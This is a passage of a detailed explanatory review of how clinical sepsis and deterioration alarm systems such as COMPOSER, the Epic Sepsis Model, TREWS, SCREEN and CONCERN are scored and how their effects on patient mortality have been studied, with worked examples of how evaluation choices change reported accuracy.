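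Clinicians dismissed a smaller share of alerts with COMPOSER-LLM, which is encouraging, but the increase in alerts is a concern. The abstract reports 2,539 alerts over 20 months with COMPOSER and 1,978 over eight months with COMPOSER-LLM, or about 127 and 247 a month. If the two counts are comparable, clinicians dismissed more alerts each month than before, perhaps 49 instead of 35. The silent trial had suggested a large drop in false alarms. More patients or a change in how the hospital recorded alerts could explain the discrepancy, but the abstract doesn't address it.

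### When the doctor already suspects sepsis

COMPOSER-LLM depends heavily on clinicians' notes. When the researchers instead asked the language model directly whether each patient had sepsis, sensitivity was 34.4%, compared with 72.1% for the full version on the same records. Both versions raise an alarm for every score above 0.75, so those scores can account for at most 34.4% of the septic patients. More than half of the patients the full version caught therefore depended on a suspicion of infection in the notes.

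If a doctor has already written "possible pneumonia", the alarm mostly confirms the doctor's judgment. In the silent trial, PPV was highest, at 81%, among patients for whom staff had already decided to order blood cultures and antibiotics. The alarm can still help as a reminder if the doctor is called away after writing the note, but that is a smaller benefit than detecting sepsis before anyone suspects it.

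There is also little time to resolve an uncertain case. COMPOSER-LLM makes its first prediction two hours after triage, and half of the septic patients in the silent trial met the criteria for sepsis within 2.3 hours. A lactate result that takes 45 minutes would come too late to warn of sepsis in many of them. A note may also come late, although the live system reads unfinished notes.

On a ward at night there may be no new note. The last entry for the man recovering from bowel surgery could be from the previous afternoon, when he was doing well. A language model reading it at four in the morning would find no suspicion of infection, so COMPOSER-LLM would raise an alarm only if his score was above 0.75.

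## How alarm systems are scored, and how scores mislead

An early-warning system may produce hundreds of risk scores during one hospital stay, and evaluators must decide which to count. COMPOSER-LLM's PPV came out too high because the researchers used one rule for counting true alarms and another for false ones. Even researchers who use consistent rules choose different ones, which can give very different results for the same alarms.

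### One patient, ten alarms

Suppose a woman with a kidney infection gets a new risk score every hour for 24 hours, and sepsis begins at hour 25. Her score is above the alarm threshold at hours 3 to 6, 14 to 16, and 20 to 22. The evaluator has to decide how long before sepsis an alarm can come and still count as true. Many systems also go silent for a few hours after each alarm to avoid repeating it every hour, and the evaluator can choose whether to include these silent periods in the scoring.

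| Window for a true alarm | Silence after each alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Window hours with an alarm | Patient detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | None | 3 | 7 | 3 of 8 | Yes |
| 8 hours | 6 hours | 1 | 2 | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 0 | 2 | 0 of 8 | No |
| 24 hours | None | 10 | 0 | 10 of 24 | Yes |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 3 | 0 | 3 of 24 | Yes |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 0 | 2 of 24 | Yes |

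Without silencing, the PPV is 30% with the eight-hour window and 100% with the 24-hour one. If the evaluator counts patients instead of alarms, the patient is one detected case, and the seven alarms that were false under the eight-hour window do not appear in the results because she later developed sepsis.

If the system stays silent for eight hours after each alarm, the patient counts as a missed case under the narrow window, because the false alarm at hour 14 suppresses the correct ones at hours 20, 21 and 22. With six hours of silence, the alarm at hour 21 gets through. The system's hourly sensitivity for her is then one in eight if silenced hours count as missed, but 100% if the evaluator excludes them, because hour 21 is the only hour left in the window. Valik and colleagues, who silenced their model for 48 hours after each alarm, apparently excluded silenced time points, since they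 evaluated its most sensitive setting on 244,741 of 391,933 possible time points.

The differences are just as large in real data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the second version of Epic's commercial sepsis model both ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% when counted by stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one, when counted by prediction, with sepsis in the next eight hours as the outcome. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alarm lowered the AUC further to 0.53, little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that early false alarms suppressed later correct ones, as happened to the woman with the kidney infection.

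The window matters just as much. In Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the same model at the same threshold had different results at the University of Michigan when the window was lengthened from four hours to the whole stay. Counted by prediction, its PPV rose from 2% to 13% and its sensitivity fell from 25% to 19%.

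The most lenient way to score an alarm system is by patient, with no time limit. Valik and colleagues object that TREWScore's evaluation counted an alarm at any time before septic shock as a success, and that a substantial share of its patients had triggered the alarm more than five days ahead. An alarm that early may have been unrelated to the shock.

Counting by stay suits a decision that staff make once, such as putting a patient on a watch list. Counting by prediction better reflects what a nurse experiences, though it overstates the workload if silencing would have stopped most repeat alarms. A hospital planning to send alarms to nurses should ask how many alarms would reach them after silencing, and how many patients would have an alarm early enough to help.

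### The PhysioNet utility score

Another approach gives each hour's prediction a credit or penalty that depends on its timing. The best-known version comes from a public competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, which Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) describe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*. Entrants trained software on intensive-care records from two hospital systems, and the organizers tested it on hidden records from both systems and a third one.

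| Time of the prediction | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |
| 12 hours before | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hours before | 1 | 0 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 |
| Any time, patient without sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

The values change linearly between the listed times, and predictions more than three hours after onset don't count. The organizers added up the values for every hour and every patient, then rescaled the total so that perfect predictions score 1 and software that never raises an alarm scores 0.

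The winning entry scored 0.360 overall, and the sixth-place entry scored 0.332. The winner scored 0.433 and 0.434 on hidden patients from the two familiar hospital systems, but −0.123 on patients from the third, which by this measure is worse than raising no alarms at all.

The penalties set how much a correct alarm counts relative to a false one. Six hours before sepsis begins, a correct alarm scores 1 point more than silence, which is 20 times the penalty for a false alarm. Three hours after onset, the difference is 40 times that penalty. The organizers chose defensible ratios, but a hospital that chose others might rank the entries differently.

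Because the score is summed over hours, it rewards constant repetition, which few wards would tolerate. Software that sounds an alarm every hour from 12 hours before sepsis to 3 hours after scores 7.5 for that patient, while software that never sounds one scores −10. The difference of 17.5 would offset 350 hours of false alarms, or about two weeks of continuous alarm on one healthy patient. Software that raises a single alarm at the ideal moment, then goes silent to avoid disturbing the nurse again, scores −9, only one point better than missing the patient entirely.

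The reward may also peak too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If that gap is typical, an alarm at the best-rewarded moment would arrive about an hour after many clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. Eight cases are too few to establish a general figure, but most evaluations also depend on the recorded onset.

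### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model, a logistic regression, produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The first widely noticed independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

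Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. Epic and its customers had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model had 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and a PPV of 12%. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis.

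Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" setup without the tuning that should come before live use. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and it recommended a higher one for doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

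The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC.

A better argument is the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not get timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all patients with sepsis, but staff would have had to respond to alarms in 38 hospital stays to find each one.

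Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis, and when. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. A billing code records only that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, so it can't show whether the model's score rose before or after the doctors noticed.

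### Counting only predictions made before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much that timing matters. For 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, they took each patient's highest score from the original Epic model before a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggested that a doctor was thinking of sepsis.

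| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. This problem is called label leakage, which means that the input data contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict. An alarm that depends on an antibiotic order may be accurate, but it can't help a doctor decide whether to order antibiotics.

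Leakage explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because there is less data and the patient is less ill. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so dependence on clinicians' behavior may account for the difference of 0.06, a little under half of the Epic model's drop.

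The AUC of 0.47 may also understate the model's performance. Sepsis began a median of five hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. A patient who never had one of these orders could contribute days of scores, and a septic patient only a few hours. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, which would lower the AUC. In the data of Tuttle and colleagues, by contrast, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, so they had few chances to set off a false alarm, and the method made the model look better than it was. Taking each patient's highest score can therefore bias the result in either direction, depending on which group is scored for longer.

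*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a news article in Becker's Hospital Review, also misreports the AUC of 0.87 as the model "correctly" identifying high-risk patients 87% of the time. The model's sensitivity was 79%, and 84% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. In the same article, Epic responded to the study by citing reports of lower mortality and faster antibiotics at hospitals using the model. Those claims are about the model's effect on care, and a model with poor accuracy could in principle still improve care by making staff more attentive.

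### The revised model

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In a 2025 test on 35,076 emergency visits, Currey and Tarabichi found that it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues then compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. With sensitivity fixed at 60%, its PPV was 13% to 26%, about twice that of the old version.

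| Evaluation | AUC by stay | AUC by prediction | PPV by stay, at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (4 hours) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Boston | 0.89 | 0.84 (8 hours) | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Boston | 0.86 | 0.62 (8 hours) | 14.5% |

The 0.62 stands out as low. Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local retraining, which probably reduced its score. They also calculated a separate AUC for each hour since admission and averaged the results. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so a model can do well in a pooled comparison partly by giving higher scores to new arrivals. Averaging hourly AUCs removes that advantage because each AUC compares only patients at the same hour since admission.

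Including patients who were never very ill also inflates accuracy. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a ward, where all patients have been admitted.

The new version seems to depend less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that accuracy did not drop significantly before treatment. Their results support this for blood cultures and antibiotics under the Sepsis-3 definition, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The lactate test may be the most relevant, because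 a lactate order is often the earliest sign that clinicians suspect sepsis (it came first in 47% of Kamran's sepsis cases).

### Scoring a system that abstains

Epic advises against using the revised model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the septic patients. The model's sensitivity there was 60% among the remaining septic patients, but it falls to 42% if the excluded patients are counted as missed.

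Every system that abstains raises the same problem. Take the example hospital, where 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and suppose the system now declines to decide on the 200 patients about whom it is least certain:

| | Decides on everyone | Abstains on 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 16 | 14 |
| Events missed | 4 | 2 |
| Events among the abstentions | – | 4 |
| False alarms | 98 | 48 |
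| PPV | 14% | 23% |
| Sensitivity, leaving abstentions out | 80% | 88% |
| Sensitivity, counting them as missed | 80% | 70% |

Abstaining raises the sensitivity by eight points if the evaluator excludes abstentions, and lowers it by ten if the evaluator counts them as misses. Counting them as misses is right if nobody acts on them. If each abstention leads to a bedside check, some of the four patients will get help, and the evaluator should report how many, along with the number of checks.

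Accuracy at one abstention rate isn't enough to judge a system, because a hospital could choose a different rate. Evaluators usually rank all cases from most to least certain, remove the least certain step by step, and plot accuracy against the share of cases that remain. As that share falls, accuracy rises if the uncertainty estimates are useful and stays flat if they are no better than abstaining at random.

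Overall accuracy is a poor choice for the vertical axis, because a system that never raised an alarm in this hospital would be 98% accurate. Separate curves for PPV and for sensitivity, with sensitivity counting abstained events in its denominator, are harder to inflate. A third curve should show how the system could perform if it used a higher alarm threshold instead of abstaining, since that also removes false alarms and gives every patient a decision.

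### Checking whether the intervals are right

An interval can only be as good as the probability at its center, so calibration needs to be checked first. Dutta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.05 for the revised Epic model, after rescaling its scores to run from 0 to 1. If that is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, it is larger than the error of a model that gave every patient a risk of zero. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so that model's error would be 0.029.

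Nobody can observe one patient's true event probability, but intervals can be roughly checked against outcomes in a group of patients. Suppose 200 patients each have an interval from 10% to 20%. If the intervals are right, between 20 and 40 of the patients should have the event, give or take chance variation. Sixty events would show that some of the intervals are wrong. Thirty would be reassuring but not conclusive, because every interval would also be wrong if half the patients had a true risk of 5% and the other half 25%, and about thirty events would still be expected.

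Researchers could test the part of the uncertainty that comes from gaps in the record by taking patients with frequent readings, hiding most of the readings, and calculating the interval from the rest. The probability calculated from the full record should fall inside a 90% interval about 90% of the time. This test wouldn't detect errors in the model itself, because they would affect both calculations. With either check, researchers should also report the width of the intervals, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value.

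### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether the true alarms are worth the false ones. Net benefit does, by putting the cost ratio *R* into the score:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms} - \text{false alarms}/R}{\text{number of patients}}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, ten false alarms cancel one true one. (Published formulas usually replace 1/*R* with the odds at the break-even probability, which is the same number.) For the example hospital, net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

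| Policy | *R* = 5 | *R* = 10 | *R* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold: 16 true, 98 false | −3.6 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| Higher threshold: 12 true, 29 false | 6.2 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Alarm for everyone: 20 true, 980 false | −176 | −78 | 0.4 |
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The higher threshold is better until *R* reaches about 17, after which the original is better. At a ratio of 5, the original threshold does more harm than having no system. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of ratios. Dutta and colleagues drew one for the revised Epic model and found a benefit only at low break-even probabilities, that is, only for hospitals that consider a miss many times worse than a false alarm.

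The original model at Michigan had 843 true alarms and 6,128 false ones, counted by stay. If one true alarm is worth ten false ones, its net benefit was about 6 per 1,000 stays, despite its AUC of 0.63. But that figure includes patients whom doctors were already treating on time. If only the 183 alarms for other patients count as true and the remaining 660 count as false, the net benefit is −13 per 1,000, and the model breaks even only if a true alarm is worth 37 false ones. The choice of which alarms to count can therefore matter more than the formula. Net benefit also counts an alarm five minutes before sepsis as much as one five hours before.

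The same calculation can include abstentions if it counts the staff time they take. Suppose a false alarm takes half an hour and a check on an abstained patient takes ten minutes, so each check counts as a third of a false alarm. At a ratio of ten, the 200 checks cancel 6.7 true alarms. If they find all four deteriorating patients, the net benefit of the abstaining system is 6.5, against 6.2 for deciding on everyone. If they find only two, it drops to 4.5, and the hospital would do better without the abstentions, even though they raise the PPV from 14% to 23%.

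## What happened to patients when alarms went live

Net benefit counts every true alarm equally, whatever staff do after it sounds. To learn whether alarms save lives, researchers have to turn a system on and compare its patients with similar patients treated without alarms. The studies so far used very different comparison groups, which explains much of the disagreement about their results.

### COMPOSER before and after

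COMPOSER, which does not score patients who are too unlike those in its training data, went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. It sent its alerts to nurses, who could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. It sent about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses said they would notify a doctor for just over half of them.

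Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 septic patients from the first 145 days after COMPOSER's launch with 5,065 from the 705 days before it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) would mean 22 lives saved. After the launch, 53.4% of patients got the full set of recommended early tests and treatments, against a predicted 48.4%.

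Both departments had COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months, and the result depends on a forecast of what mortality would have been without it. Mortality fell by only 0.8 points from 10.3% in the earlier period. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that it would otherwise have risen. Some rise was likely, because the period with COMPOSER ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter. But the forecasting model was fitted to only two winters, both during the pandemic. It adjusted for Covid infections and for how busy the departments were, though this may not have been enough.

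The number of septic patients also rose after the launch, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Patients counted as septic only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The death rate could therefore have fallen because staff identified more patients with mild infections. However, typical severity scores and lactate levels were the same in both periods, and winter probably brought in more infections anyway.

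Twenty-two lives is also a lot for so few alerts. The system sent about 1,120 alerts, or 235 a month. If a fifth of them were true, as in COMPOSER's earlier tests, it saved one life for every ten true alerts. That is about eight times the benefit of giving antibiotics three hours sooner in severe sepsis, and nearly twice the benefit in shock, as implied by Liu and colleagues' estimates. The alerts may have helped in other ways, perhaps by making staff think of sepsis more often, as Boussina and colleagues suggest. If they didn't, the estimate of 22 lives is probably too high.

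Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a "safety net" hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. The researchers didn't measure what happened to patients without sepsis. If four in five alerts were false, about 900 were for patients without sepsis, and some of those patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

### TREWS and the doctors who answered quickly

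Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics could plausibly explain the lower mortality. In their example of an 80-year-old man, the expected time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse replied that she would notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if she replied that she suspected no infection. But nurses are more likely to call a doctor about a patient who obviously has an infection, and that patient would probably have received antibiotics sooner even without an alert.

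The best-known evidence for TREWS, a descendant of TREWScore, has the same weakness. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis, according to a summary in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026). Adjusted mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

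An alert with no effect could produce a difference of that size. Suppose 1,000 septic patients set off such an alert. In 600 of them the sepsis is obvious, 12% die, and doctors confirm 80% of the alerts within three hours. In the other 400 the signs are confusing, 20% die, and doctors confirm 40% of the alerts that quickly. Mortality is then 14.0% among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours and 17.3% among the rest, a relative difference of 19%.

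Adjusting for severity removes this bias only if the patient record includes what made some cases obvious. The bias can also hide a real benefit, as in the studies of antibiotic timing. The true effect of TREWS could therefore be larger than reported, smaller, or zero.

The study couldn't show that installing TREWS saves lives, even if prompt confirmation does, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. A doctor who answers an alert quickly might have recognized the sepsis without it. Scientific American reported that the warnings allowed staff "to begin treatments nearly two hours sooner", but that figure also seems to compare prompt responders with slow ones. Taj and colleagues declined to average the TREWS and COMPOSER results because the two results measure different things.

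A more recent Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, repeats the design. Of 2,906 ward patients with a high-risk alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those patients (about 15) and 2.07% of the others (about 31). Staff chose whom to reassess, so the "usual care" group consists of patients whose alerts nobody acted on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since published a protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, for a randomized trial of this kind of alert.

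Escobar and colleagues' (2020) study of Advance Alert Monitor avoided this problem without randomizing anyone. Nineteen American hospitals adopted the system at different times, and the researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have it yet. The comparison included everyone above the threshold, whether or not staff responded. Taj and colleagues report that mortality in the 30 days after the alert was 16% lower in relative terms (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Hospitals that adopted the system early may have been improving in other ways. The system also included remote nurses who reviewed the scores, so its results can't be credited to the software alone.

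### SCREEN and the order of the wards

The SCREEN trial (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*) randomized hospital wards to test a simple alert. The alert went off when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria within 12 hours. It would not have gone off for the man recovering from bowel surgery.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes 45 wards that all began with the alerts hidden from staff, with five of them switching to visible alerts at each step. The trial ran at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021 and covered 60,055 patients.

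Among patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. But after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%). This is a reduction of about half a percentage point, or one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

Crude mortality is the wrong comparison for this trial's design because patients with hidden alerts mostly came early and patients with visible alerts mostly came later, when the pandemic had changed the wards. Covid was the diagnosis at admission for 11.8% of patients with visible alerts and 5.2% of the others. In most periods some wards had visible alerts while others didn't, which lets the analysis separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the date. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* relies on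 the crude comparison when it objects that the difference is tiny. It describes the difference as a benefit of one life per 1,000 patients, but crude mortality was slightly higher with visible alerts.

The separation still depends on a statistical model correctly describing how mortality changed over those two years. That period was hard to model because hospitals turned some wards into intensive-care units and the researchers had to drop those wards' data.

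The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. One death avoided per 206 patients comes to about 143 deaths. Critical Care Reviews, an appraisal site, gives figures for what staff did after visible and hidden alerts. At the rates for hidden alerts, about 170 fewer of the 4,299 patients with visible alerts would have had a lactate test within 12 hours, 330 fewer would have had intravenous fluids in that time, and 370 fewer would have started antibiotics during their stay. Saving 143 lives with so little extra treatment is implausible, unless patients who would have been treated anyway were treated much sooner.

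Several other outcomes changed, and some of them got worse:

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Adjusted relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | −15% |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | −14% |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | −12% |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | No clear change |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | +24% |
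| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | +20% |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | +30% |

Some of the changes are in odds rather than risk, which makes little difference for outcomes this rare. The rise in *C. difficile* would be expected if alerts led to more antibiotic use. By the same calculation as for deaths, the alerts led to about 43 extra infections and 215 extra patients on dialysis. These estimates come from adjusted analyses similar to the one behind the 143 lives saved, so a hospital that believes that figure has the same reason to take these harms seriously.

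Sensible Medicine also criticizes the trial for counting only deaths in hospital. Patients on wards with visible alerts went home slightly sooner, so a few deaths could have happened after discharge and gone uncounted. SCREEN is some evidence that a simple ward alert can save lives, but a trial in calmer years could easily show a smaller effect.

### CONCERN and the nurses' records

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomized 74 units at four American hospitals, 37 to each group, for a year. The trial compared units in the same hospitals over the same months, so a difference between the groups can't be explained by changes over time.

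The system looks for signs in nurses' charting that they are worried about a patient. A nurse might check vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires only every six, or hold back a scheduled heart drug because the pulse is low for that patient. Every hour, the software turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. The whole clinical team can see the icon, and it does not interrupt their work.

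In the CONCERN group, 181 deaths occurred in 33,024 hospital stays (0.55%), compared with 265 in 27,869 stays in the usual-care group (0.95%). After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN group (confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one death avoided for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues also report an 11.2% shorter stay, but the averages they give, 6.6 and 7.2 days, differ by about 8.6%.

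The icon passed a nurse's suspicion on to doctors who may not have shared it, which could explain why it was useful. But a one-third reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a colored icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths probably exaggerates it.

The CONCERN trial followed each patient only until death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, whichever came first. A patient who was transferred to intensive care and died there a week later therefore counted as a transfer, not a death. Unplanned transfers were 24.9% more common in the CONCERN group. The adjusted results imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers in that group. If 30 of those extra transferred patients later died, the true reduction would be about 70 deaths. Earlier transfer may well have saved some patients, so the extra transfers aren't necessarily harmful, but counting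 all deaths would be a better test.

The exclusions are more worrying because the analysis left out patients who had an order not to resuscitate, or for comfort care only, before any of the outcome events. Doctors often write such orders when they expect a patient to die. If a red icon led a team to discuss a dying patient's wishes and write an order sooner, that patient would be excluded from the CONCERN group, while a similar patient on a usual-care unit might stay in the analysis and count as a death. This could lower the CONCERN group's recorded mortality without anyone living longer.

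Patients also moved between units during their stay, which made the planned analysis by unit impossible, according to the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025). The researchers instead analyzed individual stays and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that shift. The usual-care group had 12 intensive-care units and the CONCERN group had 9, which would raise deaths under usual care. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, which probably explains why the adjusted reduction in deaths is smaller than the unadjusted 42%.

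The CONCERN trial is still the strongest single piece of evidence that an early-warning display can reduce deaths, because it randomly assigned units to have the display or not, and both groups faced the same pandemic. It is better evidence that the display reduces deaths than of how much it reduces them.

### Trials in emergency departments

Two smaller randomized trials tested sepsis alerts in emergency departments. In Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned shifts in one department to either a machine-learning alert or standard care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage with the alert, compared with 60% without it.

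The main weakness is that the result concerns speed of treatment rather than survival. If 8 more patients in every 100 got antibiotics an hour sooner, Liu and colleagues' estimate for severe sepsis implies about one life saved per 3,000 patients, which is too small an effect for a single department to detect. Staff may also have applied what they learned from the alert during shifts without it, which would make the alert look less useful than it was.

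The other trial, by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), randomized 598 patients with sepsis at one American hospital. It used Epic's sepsis model, apparently the original version, and also sent each alert to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The same model had an AUC of only 0.63 at Michigan, so having a pharmacist prepare the drug and follow up on the order may have mattered more than the accuracy of the prediction.

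An alert based on a single test has also reduced deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software read the heart tracings of hospital patients and warned their doctors about those at high risk of dying. The trial, which involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, met its main goal. Taj and colleagues point out that the benefit was concentrated in the patients the software rated as high-risk. This is expected, since only their doctors received warnings.

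### Pooled trials and null results

Pooling only randomized studies leaves the benefit uncertain. *The effect of sepsis alert systems on mortality* pooled seven randomized studies with 3,409 septic patients, all published before SCREEN. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher.

*Sepsis alert systems, mortality, and adherence in emergency departments* (Kim, Ko and Lim, 2024) reviewed 22 studies. *Do Sepsis Alert Systems Work?* (Teeter, 2024) reports that the review found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, with an interval of 9% to 29%, which excludes the possibility of no effect. This estimate is more precise than the other review's, but the precision is partly misleading. The other review found only seven randomized studies in any setting, so most of these 22 can't have been randomized, and they may share the weaknesses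 of the COMPOSER study.

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined randomized trials of several kinds of monitoring outside intensive care. Its result for alerts from predictive models is the least encouraging. The odds of death were 22% higher than with standard care, but the plausible range ran from 39% lower to more than double. Simple rule-based alerts and continuous monitoring of vital signs had no clear effect on deaths either. The researchers rated their confidence in every comparison as very low.

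This analysis is much weaker evidence against alarms than it looks. It used 13,716 observations for mortality, so it cannot have included SCREEN or CONCERN, which had about 60,000 each. The main analysis counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days, whereas SCREEN counted deaths up to 90 days. The main analysis also excluded results in the form that CONCERN reported. The remaining small trials are compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or serious harm. The review also lists a correction to the CONCERN trial, so the exact figures are worth checking before relying on them.

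The estimated reductions in mortality are oddly similar: 17% with COMPOSER, 18.7% with prompt responses to TREWS, 16% with Advance Alert Monitor and 15% in SCREEN. These studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some reason to believe that alarms reduce deaths. The agreement would be more convincing if studies with disappointing results were as likely to be published.

### A trial of abstaining

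None of this evidence shows whether patients benefit when a system accounts for the uncertainty in its predictions. The alert in SCREEN followed a fixed rule, and CONCERN gave each eligible patient a color after the first day in hospital. Neither system could abstain from assessing a patient. COMPOSER can, but the only evidence about its effect on deaths is the before-and-after comparison. Its estimated benefit is about the same as that of the simple qSOFA alert, but the hospitals and patients were too different for that similarity to be evidence for or against abstaining.

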